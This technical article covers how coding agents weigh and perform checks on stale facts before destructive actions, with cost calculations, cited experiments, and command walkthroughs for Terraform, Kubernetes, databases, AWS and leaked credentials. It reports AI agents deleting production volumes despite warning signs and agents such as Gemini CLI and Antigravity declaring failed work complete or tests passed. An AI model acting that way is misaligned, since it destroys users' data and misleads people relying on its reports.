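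| Cost of a wrong action (θ) | Act at once | Check first | Hold back | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 1 | Act |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 1 | Check |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 1 | Check |
| 500 | 50.00 | 2.69 | 1 | Hold back |

Acting and checking are equally good when θ is 2, and checking and holding back are equally good when θ is 162. The agent should act at once when θ is below 2, check when it is between 2 and 162, and hold back when it is above 162.

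Suppose that stopping to ask a person takes one hour of a developer's time and a check takes three minutes. The agent should then act without checking if a mistake would take less than two hours to repair. If the repair would take more than 162 hours, about four working weeks, one check of this quality is not enough. A record that passes the check still has a 0.6% chance of being wrong, so the expected repair time is longer than the hour it takes to ask.

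The lower limit exists because, when θ is below about 1.5, a check takes three minutes and doesn't change what the agent should do. The agent should go ahead even if the check contradicts the record, since the mistake would do so little harm and the check itself may be wrong.

A check reduces risk only if a contradiction leads to a different action. In the example, the chance that the record is wrong is 10% before the check. Afterwards it is 0.6% if the check confirms the record and 68% if it contradicts it. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these average 10%, so taking the planned action regardless of the result is no safer on average than skipping the check. In Grigorev's case, the output of `terraform plan` was a clear sign that something was wrong, but the agent went ahead before anyone had acted on it.

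### How the limits move

The limits depend heavily on the other numbers. If the record is as likely to be wrong as right, so that p is 0.5, the same check is worthwhile only when θ is between about 1.2 and 18. Checking a doubtful record becomes worthwhile at a lower θ, but more doubt remains after the check confirms it, so the agent should hold back when θ is above 18.

If the agent runs a second check of the same cost and quality whenever the first confirms the record, the average cost becomes about 0.28 + 0.00025θ, and the upper limit rises from 162 to nearly 2,900. This works only if the two checks can fail for different reasons. For example, repeating a query through the same wrong connection string will give the same result.

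A perfect check removes the upper limit, provided the loss from running the check is less than (1 − p)κ, which is 0.9 here. The agent then holds back only when the record is wrong, so the expected loss from checking is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, however large θ is. If the loss from running the check is above 0.9, holding back is better than checking whenever a mistake would be serious.

Many checks in software are quick and almost perfectly accurate. Looking up which environment a volume belongs to takes seconds, and the provider's answer is rarely wrong. If a perfect check also took three minutes, an agent that put the chance of error at one in a thousand should still check whenever a mistake would waste more than 51 hours. The loss from the PocketOS agent's deletion of a production volume was well above that threshold.

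But estimating θ correctly is harder than it looks, because the agent must consider what the action would do if the record were wrong. Deleting a staging volume does little harm, so an agent that is already sure a volume belongs to staging will skip the check. The agent should instead base its estimate on the harm that deletion would do if the volume held production data.

### Ranking the facts behind an action

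An action usually depends on several facts, so the agent also needs to decide which to check first. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) proposes EnvProbe, which scores each remembered fact by how important it is to the goal, how directly the next action depends on it, how long ago the agent last confirmed it, and how unsure the model reports being about it. The agent checks the highest-scoring fact if its score passes a threshold and the agent has budget left.

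Song and Cai tested this in small simulated worlds with GPT-4o mini. The one closest to software contains tools that depend on one another and change state as the agent works. With EnvProbe, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs about that world were correct at the end of a task, compared with 31.3% when it checked facts at regular intervals.

They then removed each part of the score in turn. Removing importance lowered the share of correct beliefs from 43.1% to 27.1%, and removing dependency lowered it to 31.0%. Removing the time since the last check lowered it only to 40.5%. Together with Nakayashiki's result on dates, this suggests that age is a poor guide to what an agent should check first. For example, a note about which servers are running may be wrong after an hour, while a note about the project's programming language is probably still right after a year.

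Ignoring the model's own uncertainty when choosing what to check raised the share of correct beliefs to 48.8%. A method that checks only what the model doubts will never find the errors the model is confident about. But the same change reduced the share of completed tasks from 20.5% to 8.2%. Every check in these worlds uses one of a fixed number of steps, so an agent can end with a more accurate picture but less work done. A database query takes up far less of a coding agent's session, but an agent that spends the whole session on checks will also get less work done.

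*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies similar choices, including whether a coding agent should test its assumptions first or try a full solution straight away. Models chose poorly even in simple settings, whether they were prompted or trained for the task. The paper's method gives the model explicit estimates of how likely its assumptions are to hold, so that it can judge whether a check is worth the effort.

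### What the calculation achieved in tests

Wang and colleagues turned their calculation into a gate, a program that examines each state-changing action before the agent runs it. The gate lists the facts on which the action depends, then estimates how likely each is to be wrong and how harmful each possible mistake would be. It runs the check with the highest net value, updates its estimates and repeats. Finally, it allows the action, blocks it, or returns it to the agent with the new information so the agent can replan.

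Wang and colleagues tested the gate in two simulators. In ToolSandbox, an assistant handles messages and phone settings, and in AppWorld, agents write code to operate imitations of everyday apps. For comparison, they adapted EnvProbe and Calibrate-Then-Act to the same tasks. In the table, "harmful" is the share of cases in which the method let a harmful action run, and "coverage" is the share in which any approved action ran.

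| Method | ToolSandbox: harmful | ToolSandbox: coverage | ToolSandbox: task success | AppWorld: harmful | AppWorld: coverage | AppWorld: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 100% | 68.23% | 18.95% | 100% | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 62.67% | 74.58% | 6.32% | 37.37% | 11.0% |
| EnvProbe | 49.00% | 87.00% | 74.48% | 17.37% | 90.53% | 23.0% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 63.61% | 96.89% | 67.71% | 13.16% | 61.05% | 18.5% |
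| Wang and colleagues' gate | 0% | 44.17% | 73.91% | 7.89% | 57.37% | 28.0% |

On ToolSandbox the gate let no harmful action through, and it let through every first proposal that was safe. An approved action ran in only 44.17% of cases because the test included so many planted changes that two thirds of the agent's first proposals were harmful, and a good gate should stop those. The gate used 38% less checking than the method that checked everything.

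Checking every remembered fact still let harmful actions through in 23.67% of cases. Some of the simulated checks were unreliable, and this method did not weigh the remaining risk before acting. An agent that runs many checks also needs a rule for deciding when their results are too weak to act on.

The gate's 0% figure covers only the errors it was built to catch. Harm still occurred in 7.03% of all ToolSandbox episodes, mostly because the agent had misunderstood the request or chosen the wrong action. OpenAI's simulation with the missing virtual machines was a failure of this kind.

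On AppWorld, checking everything reduced task success from 35.5% to 11% and let through only about 55% of the safe actions. With the gate, task success was 28%, still lower than without any checking, but harmful actions fell from 18.95% to 7.89%. The uncertainty is large because the test had only 100 tasks, and Wang and colleagues used a simplified version of the gate.

EnvProbe let many more harmful actions through than the gate. Its score does not account for how serious a mistake would be, and it has no option to refrain from acting. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the memories the same and varied only the severity of an error. Their gate checked 0% of cases at low severity, 15.8% at medium and 62.8% at high, while EnvProbe checked every case at all three levels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EnvProbe, since its designers built it to keep an agent's beliefs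 accurate and its competitors adapted it for this purpose.

The same test exposes a weakness in the gate's handling of medium-cost cases, where it let a harmful action run 64.2% of the time, presumably because those mistakes had a lower assigned cost than stopping. It let none run in the high-cost cases. Whoever sets the costs therefore decides which harms the gate allows. In these simulators, the researchers could measure the consequences and fit most of the costs from training cases, but for a company's own databases, a person would usually have to supply them.

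The estimate of p needs care too. When Wang and colleagues used the recorded confidence values directly, the gate made no checks and let harmful actions run in 65.83% of cases. That rate fell to 0% only after they adjusted the values using past cases in which they knew the truth. A developer who uses an agent's stated confidence as p will probably get a bad decision, even though the formula is sound.

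The gate must also detect that an action depends on a fact before it can check that fact. With unfamiliar types of tools and data, it missed 4% to 8% of the critical facts, and harmful actions ran in 8% to 15% of cases.

### Tests on coding agents

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested stale records on Claude Code. They found three outdated lines in the instruction files of active open-source projects: a command for running tests, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. The agent then fixed 22 small bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed. The researchers made 732 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

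The agents used the outdated test folder in 78 of 80 runs, the outdated folder in the procedure in 55 of 80, and the outdated code location in none of 84. The difference came from the tasks. Every fix in the test-folder runs ended with running the tests, so the agents needed the test command, whereas no task in the code-location runs required the file that the stale line named. This supports Song and Cai's finding that whether a task depends on a remembered fact matters more than the fact's age.

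The agents rarely mentioned the instruction file before using a stale path, and they never reopened it. By the calculation above, skipping the check was usually sensible. A wrong path added at most about two tool calls, roughly as many as a check would have taken, and the agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run.

The test command was the exception, because its failure looked like success. The old folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests. But the agents had piped its output through another program to shorten it, and the shell reported that program's success instead of the test command's failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first test command after the fix ran no tests. Sonnet noticed and ran the tests properly later, but a less careful agent could have presented an untested change as tested.

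A developer should also consider whether a mistake in a remembered fact would be noticed before it does damage. A path that no longer exists usually produces an error. But if the agent uses an old database address and that database is still running, its queries return rows, and nothing in the output shows that they come from the wrong place. Facts that can be wrong without producing an error are worth checking even when the agent has used them many times without trouble.

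The agents also never corrected the stale lines. They ran into the outdated path in 133 runs and mentioned it in their final report in 21. Their task was to fix a bug, and they weren't told to correct the file, but the next agent starts with the same wrong line. Such lines appear to be common. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories.

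They also cite an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an instruction file over the existing code in 90.1% of choices where the two conflicted. Adding one sentence telling the agents to prioritize the code reversed this. As with Nakayashiki's rule, a short instruction about which source to trust greatly changed the agents' behaviour.

None of these experiments had a coding agent choose its own checks before an irreversible action on a live system. *StateWise* (2026) describes such a situation, in which an agent relies on a stale record that lists a code branch as unprotected and overwrites the branch's history. The paper proposes correcting the stored record before letting the agent plan again. For dangerous actions, developers therefore have to rely on the calculation and on evidence from simulated offices, phones and grids.

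Dropping the `orders_old` table, for example, depends on at least two facts, that the agent is connected to the intended database and that nothing uses the table. The agent should always check the connection, because the check is quick and nearly perfect. Whether anything uses the table is harder to confirm. The date of the last new row shows whether the application still writes to the table, but a monthly report might only read from it, so the check can pass even when the agent's note is wrong. If the lost data would take months to rebuild, the loss may be above the upper limit for a check of that quality. The agent can then ask the developer, or it can make a mistake easier to undo by renaming the table and keeping it for a few weeks. If the monthly report fails, someone can restore the old name in a minute.

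## Reading live state before and after a change

An agent that checks a fact before acting has to read the right system, and the result has to stay true until it acts. A careful agent identifies the account, environment and resource, then reads the resource's current state with a read-only query. It previews the change and compares the preview with what the task implies. If the two agree, it carries out exactly what it previewed and checks the result by a different route. No published experiment appears to have tested this whole procedure on coding agents. Its steps come from tools that engineers use to change databases and cloud systems, and from incidents in which someone skipped one of the steps.

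### Identifying the account and the resource

Cloud command-line tools send each command to whichever account and project someone last selected, perhaps weeks ago in another terminal. The agent should print that selection before relying on it. Google's *Lab setup instructions and requirements* uses `gcloud auth list` to show the active Google Cloud account and `gcloud config list project` to show the project. On AWS, `aws sts get-caller-identity` prints the account number and role. For Kubernetes, which runs applications across a cluster of machines, `kubectl config current-context` prints the name of the selected context. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr()` returns the database's name and the server's address.

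An account number is useful only if the agent knows which environment it belongs to. These numbers rarely change, so a team can safely list each one with its environment in the instruction file. Names are weaker evidence of the environment. For example, a Kubernetes context is an entry in a file on the developer's machine, and an entry called "staging" can point to the production cluster.

The agent can also name the account in every command, using `--profile` on AWS, `--project` on Google Cloud or `--context` for Kubernetes. Then a developer who switches accounts in another window cannot accidentally redirect the agent's next command.

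The resource needs a unique identifier because staging and production often use the same names, and someone can delete a server and create another with the old name. But an identifier alone is not enough, as the PocketOS case showed. The agent should also look up the resource's environment and whatever is connected to it.

If possible, the agent should make these reads with a read-only credential, because a command's name can be misleading, as it was with `prisma migrate diff`.

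### Checking the working copy

The agent also needs to check the files on the developer's machine before and after a change. The project's documents may describe one branch while the folder contains another, and the database may lag behind both.

| Fact | Command | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and uncommitted changes | `git status --short --branch` | Changes that the agent did not make |
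| Installed version of a library | `python -m pip show requests` | A version outside the range that the project allows |
| Applied migrations | `npx prisma migrate status` | Migrations that the database has and the folder lacks |
| Running processes | `lsof -i :3000` | An old server still listening on the port |

Uncommitted changes matter most because Git has no copy of them. If the agent runs `git reset --hard` to undo its own work, it also discards the developer's uncommitted edits. The agent can preview `git clean` by running `git clean -n`, which lists the untracked files that would be deleted.

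Mistakes about versions and processes usually waste time without destroying anything. Typing `pip` alone may query a different Python installation from the one that runs the project, which is why the command in the table starts with `python -m`. A server that started before an edit may still be running the old code. If so, an agent that tests a correct fix still sees the old bug and tries to fix it again.

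After a bulk edit, the agent should use `git diff --stat` to check how much each file shrank. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that undo did not restore the emptied files. The user asks for an automatic stop when many files become empty, and for a check that the build ran after the last edit. Nobody has confirmed the report independently, but both requests are sensible, and an agent can follow them with any tool.

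### Previewing the change

Before running a preview, the agent should write down what it expects, such as "one setting changes and nothing disappears". If it reads the preview first, it can easily rationalize the result. The discrepancy in Grigorev's plan was hard to miss, but most are smaller.

Suppose the task is to change one setting on a database that Terraform manages:

```
terraform plan -out=change.tfplan
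Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The agent expected one change and no deletions. One addition and one deletion usually mean that Terraform cannot change this setting in place, so it will delete the database and create an empty one with the new setting. The agent should stop here, even though the numbers are small.

HashiCorp's Terraform documentation page, *terraform plan command*, describes options that make a preview less trustworthy. `-refresh=false` skips reading the live resources, so the plan ignores changes made outside Terraform. `-target` limits the plan to part of the configuration, and HashiCorp reserves it for exceptional cases because routine use can hide differences between the rest of the configuration and the live resources. An agent may add either option to speed up a slow plan or get past an error.

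The `-out` option saves the plan to a file. HashiCorp explains that when the agent applies that file, Terraform makes only the changes listed in it. Without a file, Terraform creates a new plan, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, and this may differ from the one the agent read. An agent that runs `plan`, reads the output and then runs `apply -auto-approve` therefore approves a plan it hasn't read. The saved file can contain passwords in plain text, so the agent should keep it out of Git and delete it after applying it.

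In Kubernetes, `kubectl diff -f app.yaml` compares a file with the live cluster and prints the lines that would change. With `kubectl apply --dry-run=server`, the cluster validates the request in full and then discards it. With `kubectl apply --dry-run=client`, the tool on the developer's machine prints what it would send, so the preview can succeed even if the cluster would reject the change. Many of AWS's server and disk commands also have a `--dry-run` option, but it tests only whether the caller has permission, so it would report success even for deleting a production volume.

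For a database, the agent can make the change inside a transaction, a group of statements that the database keeps or discards together:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test';
DELETE 12
ROLLBACK;
```

The third line is the output. `ROLLBACK` restores the rows, whereas `COMMIT` would make the deletion permanent. If the agent expected to delete a dozen test orders and sees `DELETE 48210`, it has misunderstood the column.

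Coding agents can get this wrong because they often run each statement as a separate command. Each `psql -c` command opens its own connection to PostgreSQL. If the agent sends `BEGIN` in one command and `DELETE` in the next, the transaction ends when the first connection closes, and the deletion takes effect immediately. The statements all have to run in one session. Even then, some changes can't be undone. PostgreSQL can roll back `DROP TABLE`, but MySQL commits it immediately, and no database rollback can unsend an email that the change caused an application to send.

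### The gap between check and action

Another process can change a system after the agent reads it and before the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault and have studied it for decades in operating systems, where an attacker might swap a file just after a program has approved it. The gap is much longer for a coding agent because the model has to read the output and write the next command. If a person has to approve that command, the gap may last for hours.

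In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study these faults in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks from an existing test set in which an assistant handles banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They counted a task as vulnerable if one step read something, such as a calendar, and a later step assumed it had not changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. The share is high partly because they had already removed all single-step tasks, and it does not measure how often anything changes between the two steps.

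The study then tested three defences with GPT-4o, an older model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Joining a risky pair into one tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five.

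Joining two calls in one program shortens the gap between them because the model no longer runs in between, but it only works when the program can test the condition for the second call. For example, a program can check that no server is using a volume and then delete it, but if the deletion depends on whether the team still needs the volume, someone has to interpret the first call's result before the second call is made.

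*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, counted only two papers on this problem. One of them found that in ten open-source browser agents, the page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks. Neither paper measured coding agents working on databases or cloud accounts, so the remedies below are based on how the tools work.

A lock can prevent others from making changes while the agent works. Terraform locks its state by default, and HashiCorp warns that disabling the lock is dangerous when other people may run commands against the same resources. But the lock stops only other Terraform runs, so a colleague can still change a server through the provider's website. Database locks are stricter but suit agents poorly. If the model spends a minute deciding what to do while it holds a lock on the `orders` table, customers may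 be unable to place orders during that minute.

A saved plan fails if Terraform's record of the infrastructure, called the state, has changed since the agent made the plan. According to a forum answer, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each version of the state has a serial number that increases with each version, and a "lineage" that identifies the series it belongs to. Terraform stores both in the plan file and compares them with the latest state when someone applies the plan. This comparison catches a colleague's Terraform run, but it can miss a change made on the provider's website, because that change produces no new version of the state until Terraform next records it. An agent should therefore apply a plan soon after making it. If Terraform rejects the plan, *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing the old plan and a new one as text and comparing them. The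 agent should then review the new plan from the start.

A conditional write closes the gap fully for the value it tests, since the system makes the comparison and the change in one operation. For example, the agent reads a customer's record, sees that it is version 7 and sends:

```
UPDATE customers SET plan = 'free', version = 8
WHERE id = 41 AND version = 7;
```

If someone else has changed the record and raised its version number, no row matches and the database prints `UPDATE 0`. This is not an error, so the agent has to check the number. Kubernetes has a similar field, `resourceVersion`, and rejects an update that carries an old value. In Git, `git push --force-with-lease=main:3f9c2d1` replaces the history of the remote branch `main` only if it is still at commit 3f9c2d1. Naming the commit is safer than using the option alone, because a background fetch can make the shorter form succeed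 when it should fail.

The agent can turn the earlier transaction into a conditional write as well. This version deletes the test orders only if there are still twelve of them:

```
DO $$
DECLARE n integer;
BEGIN
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test';
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n <> 12 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'expected 12 rows, found %', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
```

The exception cancels the deletion. Twelve different orders would still pass, so a list of their IDs is better when the rows are valuable.

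A failed conditional write shows that someone else is working on the same record, so the agent should find out what they changed before deciding whether its own change still makes sense. Simply fetching the new version number and sending the same change again defeats the purpose of the conditional write.

### Why a success message is not enough

On 21 July 2025, Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Gupta had asked it to rename its working folder and move the contents to a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. According to Vanlightly's reconstruction in *Remediation*, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success and moved the files to a folder that did not exist. It then listed the old folder, saw no files and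 declared this stage complete.

An empty source folder can mean that the move succeeded or that every file was lost, so the agent needed to list the destination. It may not have been able to do so, because the destination was beside the project folder and the agent later wrote that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside that folder. Readers quoted this message in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. An agent that cannot read the destination should copy the files, ask the user to check the copies, and only then delete the originals.

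How the files disappeared is still unclear. Gupta's explanation, which the incident record repeats, is that Windows renamed each file to the name of the missing folder, so each one overwrote the last. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had produced the analysis with the help of AI. Commenters on Hacker News disputed it, and one wrote that the Windows `move` command refuses to move several files to a single file name. According to Microsoft, the command also asks before overwriting a file by default. The record describes a PowerShell session, where `move` runs a different command, Move-Item. Microsoft says that if the folder is missing, Move-Item gives the first file the folder's name and then reports an error because that file already exists. Neither behaviour fits Gupta's explanation well. Whatever destroyed the files, listing the destination after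 moving one file would have limited the loss to that file.

Most commands also return an exit code, a number that programs use to detect failure, with 0 meaning success. The code is usually more reliable than the text. But a user's bug report about a note-taking program, *Obsidian CLI*, describes a move command that prints an error when the destination folder is missing and still returns 0. A script that checks only the code would continue despite the failure, as Gemini did.

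*Antigravity bug* (May 2026) describes an agent that said it had added several files and that the tests passed. The user found none of the new files on the disk and no trace of them in Git. If this account is right, the agent's test results could not confirm its claim because they came from the same faulty session.

An accurate message can also mean less than it seems to. When `kubectl apply` prints `configured`, the cluster has stored the new description of the application, but the application may still crash on startup. The agent can run `kubectl rollout status` to wait for the new version to start, then send the application a request to check that it works. With Terraform, the agent can run `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode` after a change. Exit code 0 means no changes remain, 1 means an error, and 2 means differences remain. But this second plan uses the same state file and login as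 the first, so a mistake in either would affect both plans. The agent can avoid relying on the state file by checking with the provider's own command-line tool, and can avoid relying on either by testing the application itself.

### When a live read is wrong

The obvious objection to this procedure is that live reads mislead too. They do, and often without an error message.

Large applications often keep replicas, copies of the main database that receive each change after a delay. An agent that adds a credit to a customer's account in the main database and then reads a replica may see the old balance and add the credit again. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT pg_is_in_recovery()` normally returns true on a replica, so the agent can check whether it is connected to one. Cloud permissions have a similar delay. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted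 AWS access key keeps working for about four seconds. An agent that tests the key immediately after deleting it could wrongly conclude that the deletion failed.

An empty result is more dangerous because the agent can mistake it for permission to go ahead. The agent may be looking in the wrong AWS region, since most commands list only one region at a time. PostgreSQL can hide rows that a user lacks permission to see and return the rest without a warning. Search tools can also wrongly return nothing. One user's report, *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths (Workaround included)*, describes a tool that returned no matches whenever the agent gave it a file's full path. According to the report, the agent then treated existing code as missing and damaged it.

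Before trusting an empty result, an agent should use the same command and login to look for something it knows exists. If a search for a program's main function also returns nothing, the search is broken. This test does not catch every error, because a user may have permission to see one row and not another. Even so, an agent can test a doubtful live read within seconds, whereas it can check a note only by reading the live system.

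Live state can show that a system differs from its documented design, but not which version is right. Suppose the configuration opens a network port but the live firewall has it closed. The firewall may have drifted from the design, or an engineer may have closed the port last night during an attack. Opening the port to match the configuration could let the attacker back in, while changing the configuration to match the firewall could make somebody's mistake permanent. Terraform's `-refresh-only` mode updates Terraform's record without touching the resources, and HashiCorp gives changes made "while responding to an incident" as a reason to use it. Someone still has to decide whether to keep the live setting or restore the documented one. The agent should ask, and if nobody is available, it should leave both as they are, report the difference and continue with work that does not depend on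 it.

### Deleting a volume that a note calls unused

In this invented example, a note from 4 August says that the staging volume `vol-0123456789abcdef0` is unused. On 7 October a developer asks the agent to delete it. The agent starts with the account:

```
aws sts get-caller-identity --query Account --output text
111122223333
```

The instruction file lists this number as the staging account, so the agent continues. With any other number, it would stop. It then reads the volume, giving the region explicitly:

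```
aws ec2 describe-volumes --region eu-west-1 \
  --volume-ids vol-0123456789abcdef0 \
  --query "Volumes[0].[State,Size,length(Attachments)]" --output text
available   200   0
```

The volume exists, holds up to 200 GB and has no server attached. This seems to confirm the note, but it describes only the present moment, and "unused" is a claim about weeks or months. AWS keeps a log of recent management actions, so the agent searches it for this volume:

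```
aws cloudtrail lookup-events --region eu-west-1 \
  --lookup-attributes \
  AttributeKey=ResourceName,AttributeValue=vol-0123456789abcdef0 \
  --query "Events[].[EventTime,EventName,Username]" --output text
2026-10-01T03:41:50+00:00   DetachVolume   monthly-report
2026-10-01T03:00:12+00:00   AttachVolume   monthly-report
2026-09-01T03:38:07+00:00   DetachVolume   monthly-report
2026-09-01T03:00:09+00:00   AttachVolume   monthly-report
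```

Something called `monthly-report` has used the volume for about forty minutes on the first of each month since September. The note was probably true in August and is now out of date. The agent does not know whether anyone needs the report, so it gives the developer both dates and asks whether to go ahead. She replies that the report was a trial, which she has now switched off, and tells the agent to keep a copy of the data for a month.

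The agent makes the copy and waits until it is complete:

```
aws ec2 create-snapshot --region eu-west-1 \
  --volume-id vol-0123456789abcdef0 --query SnapshotId --output text
snap-0fedcba9876543210
aws ec2 wait snapshot-completed --region eu-west-1 \
  --snapshot-ids snap-0fedcba9876543210
```

The last command prints nothing if the snapshot finishes and returns an error if it takes too long. On AWS, this kind of snapshot survives the deletion of its volume, unlike the backups that Grigorev and Crane had counted on. The agent then tests the deletion:

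```
aws ec2 delete-volume --region eu-west-1 \
  --volume-id vol-0123456789abcdef0 --dry-run
An error occurred (DryRunOperation) when calling the DeleteVolume
operation: Request would have succeeded, but DryRun flag is set.
```

Despite the word "error", this is the result the agent wanted, but it shows only that the agent has permission. The command itself shows what will be deleted, because it names one volume by the ID the agent has just looked up. The agent runs it again without `--dry-run`, and it prints nothing. AWS refuses to delete a volume that is attached to a server, so if the report had started again in the meantime, the command would have failed without deleting the data.

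The agent then repeats the `describe-volumes` command and receives `InvalidVolume.NotFound`. Querying the wrong region would produce the same error, but this exact command found the volume earlier, which rules that out. For a separate confirmation, the agent waits a few minutes for new log entries to appear, searches the log again, and finds one `DeleteVolume` event under its own role. It then removes the August note and gives the developer the snapshot's ID so that she can delete the snapshot in November.

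## Where credentials end up in an agent's files

In the volume example, the AWS tool was already logged in, so none of the agent's commands contained a password. Many other commands do contain one, and the harness or the agent may then copy it into files that the developer rarely opens. Some of those files become public with the project. Most of the counts below come from companies that sell security products, including Apiiro, GitGuardian, Hush Security, Lakera and Radware. These companies benefit from large numbers, so it matters what each one counted as a secret.

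### Allow rules that store a whole command

When Claude Code asks to run a command and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves an allow rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. The rule may be a pattern, such as `Bash(npm test:*)`, which covers commands that begin with `npm test`. It may also be one exact command, with everything the command contained:

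```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD='EXAMPLE-PASSWORD' psql -h db.example.com
        -U shop_admin -c 'SELECT count(*) FROM orders')"
    ]
  }
}
```

(The long rule takes up one line in a real file.) The agent usually wrote the command that contains the password. It had the value because it had read a .env file, an earlier command had printed it, or the developer had pasted it into the conversation. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, a variable set in one command is gone by the next, so the agent puts the password at the front of every command that needs it. The developer sees a long line, recognises `psql` and approves it.

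An exact rule saves little work because it matches only identical text. A query on another table brings up another prompt, and approving it stores the password again. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), a developer describes finding 37 credentials in a settings file that also synced between machines. Some gave access to cloud services and admin panels on the internet and had to be replaced immediately. A developer writing at ironPeak had been approving commands after "half a second" and noticed the stored secrets only after committing the settings file to a repository.

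Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file from 1 to 3 November 2026. According to iTnews, it found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, and 1,122 of the copies held at least one secret. These copies contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 122 Supabase service-role keys (which bypass a database's access rules), 43 logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected. One file contained the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

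Apiiro defined a secret fairly strictly. A value had to either match a known provider's key format or be a password next to a public host, and an AI reviewer also had to accept it (Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 011*). This definition excludes a password for a database on the developer's own laptop. Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets worked, although one organisation it contacted confirmed that its key was live.

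Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in Git history, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). This brings its total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Part of that total came from transcripts, which the harness writes regardless of what the developer clicks, although the total is sometimes quoted as if all of it came from the "don't ask again" option.

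A few days later, GitGuardian published a much higher count, 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Apiiro looked at what was public in early November, whereas GitGuardian counted everything developers had uploaded since January 2025, including files they later removed. GitGuardian also tested the credentials, and 5,343 of them (17%) worked when it detected them.

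The monthly number of leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian does not know why. Recent versions of Claude Code ask for permission less often, which would produce fewer stored rules, but nobody has shown that this explains the fall.

Apiiro recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands. A pattern keeps a secret out of the settings file only if the secret comes after the part of the command that the pattern keeps. A broad pattern can also give the agent access to secrets stored elsewhere. Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat found overly broad permissions, such as `Bash(python:*)`, in the settings of 67 of the 2,660 agent setups they scanned (2.5%), though they did not count leaked secrets. That rule lets the agent run any Python program without asking, and the program can read every password that the developer's account can read. UpGuard (2026) collected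 18,470 of these local settings files and found that developers granted agents extensive rights to download web content and to read, write and delete files.

### Why the ignore rule stays behind

Anthropic does not intend developers to publish this file. When Claude Code creates the file, it also adds an ignore rule, which tells Git to leave the file out of commits. According to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, Claude Code adds the rule to a personal list in the developer's home directory, not to the project's `.gitignore`. The rule stays on that machine, whereas a rule in `.gitignore` would go to everyone who copies the project.

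Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro on three situations that the personal ignore rule does not cover. Somebody may have already committed the settings file, and Git keeps tracking a committed file even if an ignore rule matches it. The folder may have become a Git repository only after Claude Code created the file. The project may also be on another machine, where Git has no such rule. A disposable container can probably cause the same problem, because an agent running inside one writes the ignore rule to the container's home directory, while the settings file is in the project folder, which the developer later commits from outside the container.

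Two commands show whether a project depends on somebody's personal list:

```
git ls-files .claude/settings.local.json
git check-ignore -v .claude/settings.local.json
/home/ana/.config/git/ignore:1:**/.claude/settings.local.json  .claude/settings.local.json
```

The first command prints nothing, so Git is not tracking the file. The second shows that the ignore rule is in Ana's home directory, so a colleague who copies the project does not get it. One line in the project's `.gitignore` would protect everyone who has not yet committed the file.

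Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro's findings on Hacker News. He argued that Claude Code makes git ignore the file when it creates it, so "in this case the files were manually created and checked in". GitGuardian's evidence contradicts the claim that the files were manually created. Infobae reports that GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found the secret each time in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, which is more consistent than people are when they write rules by hand.

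In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file containing the secret, so the claim that people checked these files in is only partly right. The figure does not show whether Claude's commit introduced the secret. A developer may also have asked for the commit without knowing what was in it, since an agent that runs `git add .` includes every file that Git does not ignore.

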